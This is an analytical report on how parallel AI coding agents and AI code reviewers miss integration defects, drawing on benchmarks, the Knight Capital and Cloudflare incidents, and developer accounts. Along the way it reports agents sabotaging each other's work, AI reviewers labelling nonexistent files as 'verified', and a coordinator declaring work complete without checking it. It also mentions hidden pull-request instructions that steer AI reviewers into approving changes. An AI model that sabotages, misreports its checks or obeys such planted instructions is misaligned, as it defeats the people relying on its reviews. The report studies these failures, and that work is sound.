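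Xia and colleagues measured interference between two changes by running the same tests on each change alone and on the two merged. They counted a failure in the merged code only if the test passed with each change alone. In their first attempt, they tested the separate changes less thoroughly than the merged ones, so faults already present in one change looked like interference.

The researchers took 417 pairs of accepted pull requests from the history of Django, a widely used framework for building websites. The pull requests in each pair had edited a file in common and could merge cleanly. Agents redid both tasks in each pair without seeing each other's work, and only one of 834 runs showed interference. The researchers then constructed tasks in which one change deliberately altered a real Django function, for example by renaming it, while an agent wrote new code that had to call it. In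 these tasks, 105 of 108 runs failed after a clean merge.

Neither rate applies to ordinary parallel work. The constructed tasks forced the agent to depend on the function that was about to change, so a rate near 100% shows only that the mechanism works on real code. The pairs from Django's history had already passed review, and their developers may have made them compatible before then. The rate for a director with unreviewed branches from several agents is probably between the two, but that range is too wide to be useful. Xia and colleagues say that measuring the rate would require records of parallel agents' work before anyone reviewed or repaired it.

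Larger groups of agents have trouble even with conflicts that git can detect. Anthropic gave groups of 10 to 80 agents 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game in a shared repository. Two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, merged a steeply smaller share of their pull requests as the groups grew. The groups of 80 opened 876 and 980 pull requests but closed few. The changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them.

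Newer models merged most of their work, but Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview did so largely by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high merge rate with substantial work on shared files. Working in separate files prevents textual conflicts but not stale prices, because the bulk-update function could be in a different file from the cache. Anthropic measured how much code the agents merged and shared, but not how often one agent's change broke another's. All the games were poor, even when the merge rate was high.

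A director would have to check how the changes interact with each other and how each might affect the system's downstream consumers. Five simultaneous changes make 10 pairs, and eight consumers would add 5 × 8 = 40 combinations of change and consumer. Spending two minutes on each of the 50 would take 100 minutes, on top of reviewing the five changes themselves. A sixth change would add five more pairs and eight more combinations with consumers.

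Even this total leaves some cases out. Xia and colleagues point out that a failure may need three or more changes together, even if every pair works, and five changes contain 10 groups of three. *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that the branches' history helps decide which pairs to test first. But the shop's revenue report wouldn't be among the eight consumers if the director had forgotten it existed.

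### The case for blaming the specification

The refund reviewers arguably did their job, which was to check the module against its specification. The module passed, and on this view the failure came earlier, when the director and designer didn't ask what else used the order status. If reviewers had to search the whole system for every small change, review would take far longer, and most searches would find nothing.

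A reviewer can't tell from the code what the revenue figure should be. Finance might want to subtract a refund from the day of the sale or from the day the customer got the money back, and only finance can settle that. If the report were a spreadsheet on an accountant's computer, a reviewer wouldn't find it by searching the repository. The old program's design is also partly at fault. It accepts every status except "refunded", so it silently miscounts any new status that should reduce revenue. If it had listed the statuses it could handle, it could have stopped with an error on the first partial refund.

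A reviewer doesn't need to know the right figure to find the dependency. Searching the repository for programs that read the order status might turn up the report in minutes, and the reviewer could then ask finance what to do. In Rahman and colleagues' survey, 312 responses were about checking that nothing was missing, which suggests that many reviewers see such searches as part of their work. Even if the plan was at fault, review was still involved, because the director reviewed the plan too.

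The argument is even weaker for simultaneous changes. In another experiment, Anthropic told three agents to translate the same program into three different languages, without telling them about one another. The instructions could not all be satisfied, and the agents began sabotaging each other's work. That was clearly a failure of specification. The instructions behind the stale price, however, were compatible, because a shop can have both a price cache and bulk updates, and each request made sense for the code that existed when the agent started.

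The agents lacked information about each other's work. When Xia and colleagues kept the agent's task the same but added a short message describing the other, finished change, 89 of the 108 constructed runs succeeded. This result is hard to explain if the original request was at fault. However, the message was complete and accurate, and a message about unfinished work might not be.

Reviewers can therefore reasonably be expected to find dependencies that a repository search or a test of the merged code would reveal, but not to know about a private spreadsheet or choose the shop's accounting rules. The revenue report was a program that read the same table as the refund module, so the reviewers could have found it if its code was in the repository.

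## Whether more AI reviewers find what the first one missed

The shop's director could ask a second or third model to review the refund module. Whether that helps depends on why the first model missed the report.

### Independent and shared misses

A reviewer sometimes misses a defect because it misreads a line or stops searching too early, and another reviewer may catch it. But if nothing in the plan or diff reveals the defect, other reviewers given only that material will miss it too.

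Most real cases probably mix the two. Let s be the share of defects that the reviewers' material can't reveal, and p the chance that one reviewer misses a defect that the material does reveal. If those slips are independent, the share of defects that n reviewers all miss is:

s + (1 − s)pⁿ

In every row of this table, a single reviewer misses 40% of defects, the same rate as in the earlier estimate for the refund module.

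| Share the material can't reveal (s) | 1 reviewer | 2 reviewers | 3 reviewers | 5 reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | 16% | 6.4% | 1.0% |
| 10% | 40% | 20% | 13.3% | 10.4% |
| 20% | 40% | 25% | 21.3% | 20.1% |
| 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |

At s = 20%, the second reviewer lowers the miss rate by 15 percentage points and the third by fewer than 4. Adding more reviewers never brings it below 20%. To lower s, someone has to give the reviewers more to look at, such as the whole repository or a list of who uses the order table.

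More reviewers also raise more false alarms. If three reviewers err independently and each wrongly rejects 6% of sound changes, about 17% of sound changes will get at least one rejection. The director could ignore objections unless all three agree, but then reviewers who each catch 60% of defects would stop only 22% of them.

### When one vendor's model reviews another's code

In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 116 recent programming-contest problems of medium or high difficulty. Each model wrote a solution to every problem. A reviewer that couldn't run code then received the problem and the draft, and returned the draft either unchanged or corrected. Hidden tests scored the programs before and after review.

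| Writer | Reviewer | Passed before | Passed after | Repaired | Broken | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude | 83 | 104 | 26 | 5 | +21 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 83 | 98 | 21 | 6 | +15 |
| Claude | Claude | 106 | 106 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Claude | GPT-5.5 | 106 | 96 | 3 | 13 | −10 |

GPT-5.5 gained most of the benefit by reviewing its own drafts, so a second vendor helped but wasn't essential. Claude's drafts included only ten failures and 106 working programs, so a reviewer had few programs to fix and many it could break. In one case, GPT-5.5 rewrote a working solution with a different data structure, and the new version failed. Claude was also the stronger programmer, and Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of who reviews whom from this difference in ability.

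The scores measure editing as well as review, because the reviewer always had to return a program, not just comments. At least one "repair" only removed formatting marks that had stopped the evaluator from reading the solution. If the reviewer had sent comments instead, someone could have rejected the bad ones, though that takes time. Imbue (2026), a company that ran experiments with 175 tasks from real repositories, also warns that automatic review and repair can make correct code worse. It advises letting the repairing agent skip hard issues and leave them to people.

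Contest problems don't test for integration gaps, because the problem statement contains everything the program must do and no other code uses the result. In the formula, this means s is close to zero, which is where extra reviewers help most. The shop's director therefore can't learn from these results whether Claude would find a forgotten revenue report that GPT-5.5 had missed.

### More effort or a different model

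A director can also raise the same model's effort setting, which controls how much it thinks and how much it uses its tools. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) compared three Claude models at three effort settings. Two of the three researchers work for Trust My Bot, whose software puts every change through an AI reviewer.

The models reviewed 90 patches (small sets of changes) that coding agents had written for the web framework Django. All 90 had passed a benchmark's ordinary tests. The researchers classified 55 as wrong and 35 as correct, using stricter tests and their own recheck. The models had access to the repository and could run code, but couldn't see the stricter tests.

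| Model | Wrong patches accepted at low, medium and high effort (of 55) | Correct patches rejected (of 35) | Cost per review at high effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 37, 26, 25 | 2, 2, 2 | $0.120 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 36, 33, 27 | 2, 3, 3 | $0.047 |
| Haiku 5.5 | 43, 35, 28 | 2, 7, 4 | $0.008 |

More effort helped every model, but Opus gained almost nothing beyond medium. About one in six Django patches that pass the ordinary tests is wrong. At that rate, review by Opus at medium effort raises the share of accepted patches that are correct from 83% to 91%.

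Opus at medium effort accepted 26 wrong patches. According to the patch-by-patch results, a second review by Opus at high effort would have caught two of them, while one by Haiku at high effort would have caught five for about a fifteenth of the price. In this small sample, using a different model was better value than using the same model at higher effort, though Haiku would also have raised up to four false alarms.

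Most of the misses were shared, however. Opus at medium effort and Haiku at high effort both accepted the same 21 of the 55 wrong patches. If their misses had been independent, they would have shared about 13 (26/55 × 28/55 × 55). The patch explained far more of the variation in catches than the model and effort setting did. All three models come from Anthropic, so a model from another company might share fewer misses with them.

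Some of these shared acceptances may be reasonable, because for 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the stricter test may demand something the original request did not. Without those 32, none of the three models shows a statistically reliable gain from high effort over low.

The reviewers had also noticed many of the problems they let through. Across all nine combinations of model and effort, they accepted wrong patches 290 times, and in 111 of those reviews they named the defect that made the patch wrong. An extra reviewer adds little in such cases if the director looks only at the verdicts. Someone has to read the comments and decide whether the problem matters.

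Shen and colleagues also tested whether Opus had memorized Django's official fixes during training. At medium effort, it accepted 64% of wrong patches when it could reproduce the whole fix and 27% when it could reproduce only part of it. Opus may have compared those patches with a memorized fix instead of checking them against the code, although the issues with memorized fixes may also have been harder to review. Django's code is public, so other vendors' models may have the same weakness.

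### Two months of reviews by several models

Real work contains a wider mix of defects than contest problems or patches to one framework. *A Single LLM Is an Incomplete Code Reviewer* (Stone, 2026) analyses reviews that one software team collected between April and June 2026. Two to four models independently reviewed each of 18 pieces of work, mostly code, and each model then revised its own report after a prompt to be more critical. A Claude model helped draft the list of real defects, and a person checked the list.

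Of the 154 defects on the list, 87 (56.5%) were each found by only one model. The best model caught 64% of the defects in the work it reviewed, six others caught between 47% and 61%, and the weakest caught 15%. These rates overstate how much the models catch, because the list consists almost entirely of defects that at least one of them found.

Stone also estimates how coverage grows with the number of vendors, from 33.6% of the defects with one to 57.1% with two, 74.6% with three, and 100% with all five. This curve exaggerates the benefit of a second vendor because it includes defects in work a vendor's models never reviewed as misses. For example, Google's model found six of the 39 defects in the work it reviewed, but the curve uses six out of 154.

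Pairs of models that reviewed the same work give a fairer measure. GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi k2.6 together found 76 defects, including 27 that both found. Each model found about 52 on average, so adding the second raised the total by nearly half. This substantial gain suggests that many of the misses were slips that another reviewer could catch.

The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many defects both models missed. Suppose each found 52 defects. The 27 in common mean that each caught about 52% of what the other found. If they worked independently, each also caught about 52% of all the defects, which implies a total of around 100, about two dozen more than the pair found. The true total is higher if the same defects tend to be hard for both models, and higher still if there were defects that neither had the information to recognise.

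A reviewer from the same vendor as the coding model can also get a different result. Claude models sometimes reviewed code that Claude had written in a separate session. They missed some defects that other vendors' models caught, but found the most consequential defects that the rest of the panel had missed.

Severe defects still got past several rounds of review by several models, though the record does not include a count of integration gaps. All the reviewers had instructions to trace callers and assess downstream consumers, but they sometimes checked a change's logic and data types without checking that the names it used existed in the real database. Stone recommends using two or three models as a first pass and having a person check each finding against the code, because some reviewers cited files that did not exist and labelled the evidence "verified".

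### How a benchmark can hide integration gaps

A benchmark's score depends on which defects its builders include. Maddila, Rashik and colleagues (2026), in *From Code Review to Code Critique*, tested a review system at Meta on 298 code changes, using human reviewers' comments as the answer key. They dropped any comment that a reviewer couldn't have made from the diff alone. That filter is fair to a system that sees only the diff and some surrounding material, but it would have removed a colleague's warning to the shop that finance's report reads the order status. A system that overlooked the report would then have scored no lower. The researchers acknowledge only that the filter may inflate precision.

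Their measure of "drift" has a similar blind spot. It compares what the developer wanted with what the agent changed, so the refund module would score as well aligned because it did exactly what the director asked.

Other benchmarks include effects outside the diff but give reviewers little chance to find them. In *SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026), 43 of 350 pull requests have a problem in a file that depends on the changed code. The models received prepared extracts of only 2,000 to 2,500 tokens (roughly, pieces of words) and couldn't open other files. Kumar describes detection of these problems as near zero, but the published breakdown doesn't support that. With the diff-only material, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored poorly on both these problems (0.17) and problems visible in the changed lines (0.18), and these are composite scores, not detection rates.

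Adding more prepared material made all eight models in that test worse. A likely reason, according to *AACR-Bench* (2026), is that automatically selected extracts are often irrelevant to the problem. Reviewers are then reliable only on problems visible in the diff itself, such as spelling errors. Agents that look up files as they need them have an advantage.

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports the test closest to a real reviewer's work. Each AI reviewer received a whole repository and a proposed change, without being told that the change contained a bug. The 1,800 tasks came from 98 open-source projects and two large private repositories at one company. On the open-source tasks, the best reviewer, which used Claude Opus 5, named the known bug among its first five comments 71.9% of the time, compared with 47.7% for a model from five months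 earlier.

Reviewers did worse on bugs that required reasoning about distant code. On the private repositories, where more bugs depended on knowledge of the project, performance fell by up to 25.5%. Reviewers spent most of their turns reading and searching, and Opus 5 ran code in fewer than 10% of its turns.

The experiment also compared adding reviewers with giving one reviewer better instructions. Multi-agent arrangements improved detection by 4.7% at 5.55 times the cost. Prompts that encouraged a single reviewer to explore the repository more improved detection by up to 5.8% at 1.1 times the cost. In the formula, more exploration can lower s, while adding a reviewer that reads the same files lowers only the share missed through slips.

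Even this benchmark would probably exclude the revenue report bug. To trace a bug discovered after a merge, Yang and colleagues took the lines that a later fix changed and used git's history to find the pull request that had last edited them. If the shop fixed the report by changing its old condition, the history would lead to the person who wrote the report years ago, not to the refund pull request. The refund pull request could enter the benchmark only if a human reviewer had noticed the problem before the merge, or if the shop had fixed the refund module instead.

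One task in *Agent Retrieval Bench* (2026) gives a search system an edit and requires it to find the other files that the edit affects. The correct answers rely on evidence of files that developers changed, so they can't include a program that everyone forgot. The benchmark also tests whether a system finds the right file, not whether a reviewer would recognise the danger in it.

None of these benchmarks both gives reviewers a whole repository and separately scores the harm a change does to code that nobody edited. Their headline figures also vary widely. The best agent in *CR-Bench-v2* (2026) found only about a third of known defects, less than half the best rate in Yang and colleagues' test. A director can't assume that either rate applies to integration gaps. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) suggests that a project look for more local evidence by searching its own review history for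 the existing code that reviewers mention most often. Those comments could also supply test cases, though again only for dependencies that someone remembered.

### The argument for ending human review

Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, argues that agents should replace mandatory human inspection for most changes. The argument has three premises.

**Agents can meet every goal of review at lower cost.** Monperrus lists four goals: finding defects, enforcing standards, passing on knowledge and keeping the team aware of how the code is changing. For ordinary defects, the evidence for this claim is stronger than it was in earlier tests. Yang and colleagues' best reviewer caught 64.2% of open-source bugs that people had found only after the merge, and an Opus review in Shen and colleagues' experiment cost around ten cents.

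However, the same reviewer missed about a fifth of the bugs that human reviewers had caught before the merge. The case is also weaker for the other goals. Agents can explain a change on request, but Monperrus doesn't separately argue that they keep a team aware of its codebase. A team needs that awareness to remember that finance relies on the order table.

**Human review of AI-written code is a dead end.** Monperrus argues that people approve such code because it looks right and careful reading takes too much effort, and that agents will produce it faster than people can read it. Spinellis argues in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* that even faulty AI code looks plausible because language models produce likely sequences of text, and that complacency about automation makes the problem worse. The laboratory participants who missed most of the silent defects fit this account.

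Company records offer less support for the claim that human review is weak, since reviewers sent back more changes after firms adopted coding agents. The evidence for the workload problem is stronger. Even if human review is weak, AI review may not be enough, because both can miss the same defect.

Monperrus argues that the drawbacks of human review now outweigh its benefits, citing estimates that developers at large organisations spend 10–15% of their time on review and reasoning that people add less as agents catch more. Whether this is true depends on the change. Suppose a human review takes 15 minutes and an escaped defect takes 40 hours to trace and repair. Review saves as much time as it takes if it prevents one such defect in every 160 changes. If a mistake would take only an hour to fix, review has to prevent one in every four changes. Monperrus is probably right about many small,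 easily reversed changes, but the argument is weakest for integration gaps, which can be rare and take a long time to repair.

In Meta's trial, developers could check their own changes with AI help and merge them without a colleague's prior approval. Maddila and colleagues report no defects attributed to these changes, but developers later reversed 0.33% of them, compared with 0.17% of standard changes. The difference could reflect the kinds of change involved, since teams opted in and only some changes qualified. A person still vouched for each change, so the trial did not test removing people from review entirely.

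### Replies to the objections

To catch missed defects, Monperrus proposes requiring approval for each change from several independent agents, possibly based on different models. Stone's record supports this for defects that the agents have the means to find, but it doesn't help when they lack the necessary information. Monperrus also wants agents to report when they are unsure, but an agent that has never come across the revenue report has no reason to be unsure about it.

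Another objection is that judging a system's architecture requires human understanding. Monperrus replies that this work belongs in design documents and dedicated architecture reviews, because reviewers of individual changes mostly comment on surface faults and style. This is a good reply about long-term design, but moving the decision earlier doesn't guarantee a better one. For example, the shop's director approved a written design before any code existed, and that design left out the report.

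The objection about accountability is that law and company practice expect a named person to answer for a decision, and that agents may overlook harm to privacy or fairness. Monperrus replies that ethical questions belong in the requirements and in monitoring after release, and that agents can pass uncertain or risky changes to a person. Requirements are a better place to decide what data a product may collect, but someone must still answer for a change that nobody classed as risky. A company could name the director in advance, though someone responsible for code they have no time to examine has little control over the outcome.

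Monperrus concedes more on security, acknowledging that no complete defence exists against instructions hidden in a pull request to make an AI reviewer approve it. Adding AI reviewers is only a partial safeguard, because they would all read the same instructions.

### The case for keeping a person

A human reviewer who reads only the plan and the diff is missing the same information the models are missing. The shop would benefit from a person who remembers that finance receives a nightly figure, or who knows who to ask. Whether that person reads the code line by line matters less.

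A person can also act on what the models have found. In Shen and colleagues' experiment, 163 of the 290 mistaken acceptances came with a specific concern about how the code worked. A director who read those comments might have stopped some of the patches. The researchers didn't count how often reviewers raised similar concerns about correct patches, so reading the comments might also have wasted a lot of time.

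Putting people and models together doesn't automatically combine their strengths. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled study in which AI-written reviews led expert developers to find additional minor issues but no additional serious ones, and saved them no time. The AI comments had redirected their attention. This is a reason to have people focus on questions the models can't settle, such as how the finance team wants to count a refund.

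How much human review is worth keeping also depends on the software. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Code Review*, contrasts a solo developer who has no users with a team maintaining a ten-year-old application. The solo developer can accept Monperrus's proposal at little risk. The team has more old code, more people relying on it and probably more unwritten rules.

Monperrus would keep people for high-risk changes, new architecture, regulated code and changes that depend on requirements no agent has seen. The last exception covers the refund module, because finance's rule for counting revenue was not in the material the agents received. Such a change is hard to recognise beforehand, and in this case the director, the designer and the reviewer all thought they were adding a small, self-contained module.

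## Case reports from real projects

The shop's refund module is invented, but real companies have had failures of the same kind. Two of these failures are described in primary documents detailed enough to follow step by step. Neither is reported to have involved AI agents, so the two cases show how integration gaps arise in ordinary software work. Case reports can establish that a mechanism occurs but not how often, because few people write up changes that caused no trouble.

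### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a US broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described what went wrong at the firm in a 2013 settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, which Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight's order router took in a customer's order and sent smaller orders to the exchanges until it had filled the original. An old function in the router, called Power Peg, counted the shares already traded and stopped when the order was filled. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counting step elsewhere in the router without retesting Power Peg, which would no longer stop if it ran.

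In July 2012, Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors. The code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag (a yes/no setting on an order) that had once activated Power Peg. Knight installed the code over several days, starting on 27 July. A technician missed one of the router's eight servers, and no second person checked the work.

When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth interpreted the flag by its old meaning and ran Power Peg. Over 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades. Knight lost more than $460 million and later agreed to pay $12 million to settle the SEC's charges.

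A reviewer reading the 2012 change would presumably have seen new code added, Power Peg removed and a flag given a new meaning. The new code worked correctly on the seven servers that received it. The failure required a server still running the old code, and a diff doesn't show which code each server is running. The reviewer could have found the danger only by asking what a server without the update would do with the flag. A new flag would probably have avoided the problem, because the old code would not have responded to it.

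Reviewers had a better chance of catching the problem in the 2005 change because it took the counting step out of Power Peg itself. But a reviewer who believed nobody would run Power Peg again had little reason to test it.

Knight also missed a warning. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30, because Knight hadn't designed such messages as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. Later, while trying to stop the losses, Knight removed the new code from the seven healthy servers. Orders were still arriving with the flag meant for that code, so those servers began running Power Peg too.

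### Cloudflare, 18 November 2025

Cloudflare's network carries traffic between websites and their visitors. In a post-mortem published on the day of an outage, Cloudflare (2025) traced the failure to a change in database permissions at 11:05 UTC.

Database users already had indirect access to a set of underlying tables. The change made this access explicit, which also let users see descriptions of those tables. One existing program looked up a table's columns by table name, without specifying the database. The lookup had previously returned columns from only one database but now returned them from two, so many columns appeared more than once.

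The program used this list to build a file of "features", the traits a machine-learning model uses to detect bots. Every few minutes, the file went out to every machine in the network. To save time, the traffic software on those machines set aside memory for a fixed maximum of 200 features, when only about 60 were in use. The new file exceeded the maximum, and the software crashed because its code didn't handle that error. Websites across the network began returning error pages. Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, and everything was back to normal at 17:06.

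According to the post-mortem, the file doubled in size, but the list must have more than tripled to go from 60 to over 200, unless the figure of 60 leaves something out.

Someone reviewing the permission change alone would have seen a reasonable security improvement that gave users more accurate information about tables they could already use. Nothing in it concerned bots or memory. To foresee the outage, the reviewer would have had to find the query, then the file built from its results, and then the limit in the software that loaded the file. A text search might have turned up the query, but a reviewer who stopped there would have expected duplicate rows in a list, which would have seemed a minor problem.

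The gradual rollout of the permission change didn't contain the damage, because the file it affected still went to the whole network at once. The gradual rollout also made the cause harder to find, because every five minutes the program produced either a good or a bad file, depending on which part of the database it queried. The network kept recovering and failing again, and engineers at first suspected an attack.

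Customers on an older version of the traffic software had every visitor assigned a bot score of zero, with no error pages. Websites that blocked suspected bots would have turned away many real people. This failure more closely resembles the one in the shop's revenue report, which also kept running and produced wrong numbers.

### Seven AI roles on one website

First-hand accounts of directing several models are weaker evidence than these two documents, because each usually comes from one participant and describes a project that outsiders can't inspect. *The Verification Gap* describes how the owner of a calligraphy website and seven AI roles followed up an 88-minute outage in March 2026. An integration gap caused the outage. The data program and the website each worked on their own, but the program had produced plain text where the website expected structured records.

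One AI role coordinated the work, three specialized in the website, the data and security, and three implemented the plan. The owner copied messages between their windows. The specialists improved the coordinator's draft considerably. For example, the data specialist found 14 fields where the coordinator had listed seven. But when the specialists reported that all 15 pieces of work were done, the coordinator declared the plan complete without checking any of them.

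The owner then asked, "How do you know this actually works?" Agents sent to investigate found that two new monitoring checks tested only whether a page loaded. According to a comment in the code, the checks covered the section on what a name means. But they discarded the page's content, so both would have passed even if all the meanings had vanished from the database.

The owner also caught a mistake about the page for the name Amy. He had suggested it as a test page because it displayed all four of the site's product types. An agent looked up Amy's record, found no meaning listed for the name, and concluded that the page could display only two. The coordinator accepted this and logged the suggestion as the owner's error. But a recent rebuild had wiped Amy's data, and apparently that of hundreds of other names. The owner knew Amy's record was wrong because he had built the site's landing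 page around that name.

The account concludes that, for now, only the human could have caught these two problems. That is doubtful for the monitoring checks, since agents found the fault as soon as someone told them to look. A standing instruction to test finished work might have been enough. The conclusion is more plausible for Amy, where the agents had described the current data correctly but needed to know what it should have been. Even that information was in the project's conversation history, but none of the agents connected it with the empty record.

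### An upgrade with two vendors' models

*Two vendors, one standard* describes an August 2026 upgrade to an open-source collection of skills for coding agents. The developer planned the work with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. OpenAI's Codex then carried out the written plan without access to the planning conversation, working unattended until past midnight and resuming the next morning. The developer approved certain reserved decisions, one of them from a train. Claude then reviewed the result and found two serious gaps.

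The first was in a new gate meant to block commits that break the project's rules. The gate passed all its tests, but the setting that activates it was missing from the machine it was supposed to protect, so commits there had been going through unchecked. After a session switched the gate on, it immediately blocked a commit from that same session because the commit lacked a required attribution.

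The second gap was that Codex had saved the project's decisions and findings on a side branch that nobody had merged, so later sessions working from the main branch would not have had them.

Both gaps resemble Knight's missed server because the code was right but the place where it had to take effect was not set up correctly. The reviewing model had also helped write the plan, so this case shows that a designer doesn't always repeat its own omissions when it reviews. It doesn't show that using two vendors helped, because nobody tried the same upgrade with one vendor and the developer was using the project to demonstrate their own method.

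### Other missed paths

*The migration that was finished until a stranger looked* (2026), from the same website, comes closest to the case of a reviewer approving new code while old code stays in use. It describes a migration, which replaces every use of an old component with a new one, that appeared finished until a fresh reviewer found three kinds of leftovers: code generated by the build process, copies of outside code kept inside the project, and calls whose names the program assembles as it runs. The original inventory had covered only files that people write. A search for the old name can therefore find nothing while the old code is still in use, which also limits how much a director can conclude from not finding a dependency.

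The person directing the agents can be the one who leaves out necessary information. In *I Run a Dev Team of 3 AIs*, Art describes telling Codex to remove an old parser (a program that interprets structured text). Art thought the instruction implied that a replacement already existed, but didn't say so. Codex wrote another one, about 900 lines long and in the wrong programming language.

A reviewer may also overlook a design problem in code it has been asked to inspect. In madewithlove's *Three Codexes walk into a codebase*, one agent restructured old code to match a developer's design, and a second, which started without knowing how the first had done the work, checked the result against the same design. The design required a coordinating component to put steps in order and leave decisions to other parts. Four lines of the new code had that component make a decision, and the developer noticed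 them before the agents did. The reviewer's independence from the implementer wasn't enough for it to catch the problem first, even though the problem involved no hidden dependency.

Apache SkyWalking's *Agentic Vibe Coding in a Mature OSS Project* (2026) describes a similar division of labour on an established open-source monitoring system. Claude Code wrote most of the code, Gemini reviewed every major pull request, and Codex did small, well-defined jobs. The architect approved the plan before coding began and says that knowing the system's internals made the plan possible. This fits the cases in which people caught what models had missed, but the architect had no version of the project planned by AI alone for comparison.

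Counting who caught the problem across such accounts would be misleading, because some outcomes are more likely to be written up than others. Lovelace's *Three AIs Missed It. One Human Didn't* (2026) makes an appealing story because a human caught what the AIs missed. A developer whose AI reviewer finds a routine bug has less reason to write about it, and problems that everyone missed go unreported until someone finds them.

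A developer writing for Shopware, which makes online-shop software, ran into the same limit when comparing reviews by several models. The developer knew what each model had reported, but not what they had all missed. The Claude models that caught one bug also had the project's memory files, so their success may have come from better notes or from a different way of reading code.

### Personal limits on parallel agents

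The best-documented change in how many agents one person can supervise comes from a June 2026 post by the developer Rémy Duthu on the website of Mergify, which sells tools for merging and reviewing code. Duthu had published advice in March to run no more than two agents at once, but he later ran as many as a dozen and found that less tiring. The post promotes one of Mergify's tools, and the company benefits if readers decide that review is their bottleneck.

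The agents could now take a task from a clear goal to a pull request with little help. Duthu had also realised that the load consisted of two separate problems. The first was noticing which agent needed attention now. The second was finding a session again days later, when a colleague's comments arrived and only that session contained the reasons for the code. Duthu had spent hours searching through branches, folders and about forty terminal tabs. A status screen helped with the first problem. For the second, Duthu gave sessions clear names and kept each one open until its code was in use.

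Because of this habit, "a dozen" overstates how much work Duthu supervises at once. Some of the open sessions have finished and are waiting for review, so they don't count towards fan-out. Duthu writes that more than two sessions rarely need attention in the same five minutes, and that two simultaneous interruptions are as disruptive as ever. Many of the tasks were also small backlog chores, about 30 of which Duthu finished in three weeks.

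Some of the work shifted to Duthu's colleagues. Duthu admits that review got worse and that the extra output made reviewing more work for them. Duthu's review time per agent may have fallen more than the team's total review time. AI reviewers now examine each change before a colleague sees it, but Duthu calls it an assumption that they catch what a careful person would.

Osmani's limit in *Your parallel Agent limit* (2026) is lower, at three or four agents. Osmani plans a two-hour session so that each agent's work will take no more than 30 minutes to review. In the fan-out formula, this means k = 0.25, which gives 4.2 agents with the 8 minutes of other attention assumed earlier. That result is encouragingly close to Osmani's limit, but the 8 minutes came from an invented example.

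Osmani finds that three well-reviewed sessions produce more code worth merging than six half-supervised ones, and recommends stopping when confidence in the accepted work starts to drop. That drop may come too late, because in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, people were confident in most of the solutions that still contained a silent defect.

*Ten worktrees, ten agents, one merge train* (2026) describes how the maker of Bernstein, a tool for running coding agents, gave ten agents one feature each and merged all ten pull requests within about 70 minutes. Git stopped three merges because the agents had edited the same part of one file, where the program registers its commands. Each edit was correct alone, and each conflict took less than two minutes to resolve. Three agents also wrote files into the wrong folder.

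The maker reports reading every pull request before merging it. The release contained about 12,000 new lines, so even reading for all 70 minutes would have meant covering about 170 lines a minute. At that speed a person can check that each agent stayed within its assigned area, but can hardly work out how the code affects older features. The existing tests still passed, but the account ends at the release, before slower failures would have had time to appear.

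Using many agents doesn't necessarily free up the person directing them, either. In *The Sol/Fable Leap*, wrenchatwork describes rebuilding two side projects in July 2026 with a fleet of models from two vendors. The work took roughly 100 hours of active involvement and more than 2,000 prompts. If both figures cover the same work, wrenchatwork sent a prompt about every three minutes.

### Proving Fermat's Last Theorem with up to 1,000 agents

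Two Anthropic projects to prove Fermat's Last Theorem went far beyond these numbers. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first proof in 1995. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (September 2026) presents the first complete proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. In November, Martin and colleagues (2026) reported in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* that a much larger team of agents had proved it again.

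| | First proof, published in September | Second proof, published in November |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Dozens | 1,000 |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Length | 13 million lines | About one-seventh of that |
| Text generated | About 6 billion tokens | About one-third of that |
| Human direction during the run | Occasional instructions on priorities | None |
| How agents kept track of the work | A platform built for mathematical proofs | A general-purpose database |

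The second team started with 60 statements to prove, a one-sentence sketch of the approach and 47 lemmas (smaller results used in a larger proof) that the first team had already proved. A lead agent divided the work among 999 helpers. The extra agents were not the only reason for the speed, because much of the design was in place before the run began and a newer model did the work.

Lean could check the output of 1,000 agents, which no director could have reviewed. In the fan-out formula, this brings k for the human close to zero and removes the limit on the number of agents. Lean also checks how the parts fit together. Each theorem states exactly what it guarantees, and other proofs may rely only on that statement. If the statement changes, Lean rejects every proof that no longer follows from it.

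Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* includes a good example of why it helps to know what a change has broken. After a move to newer versions of Lean and its mathematics library, 7,620 of the 29,511 proof files had to change, and 5,672 of them needed individual repair. That is a lot of work, but anyone rebuilding the project would know which files still failed. Cloudflare's engineers had no comparable list of failures when they changed database permissions.

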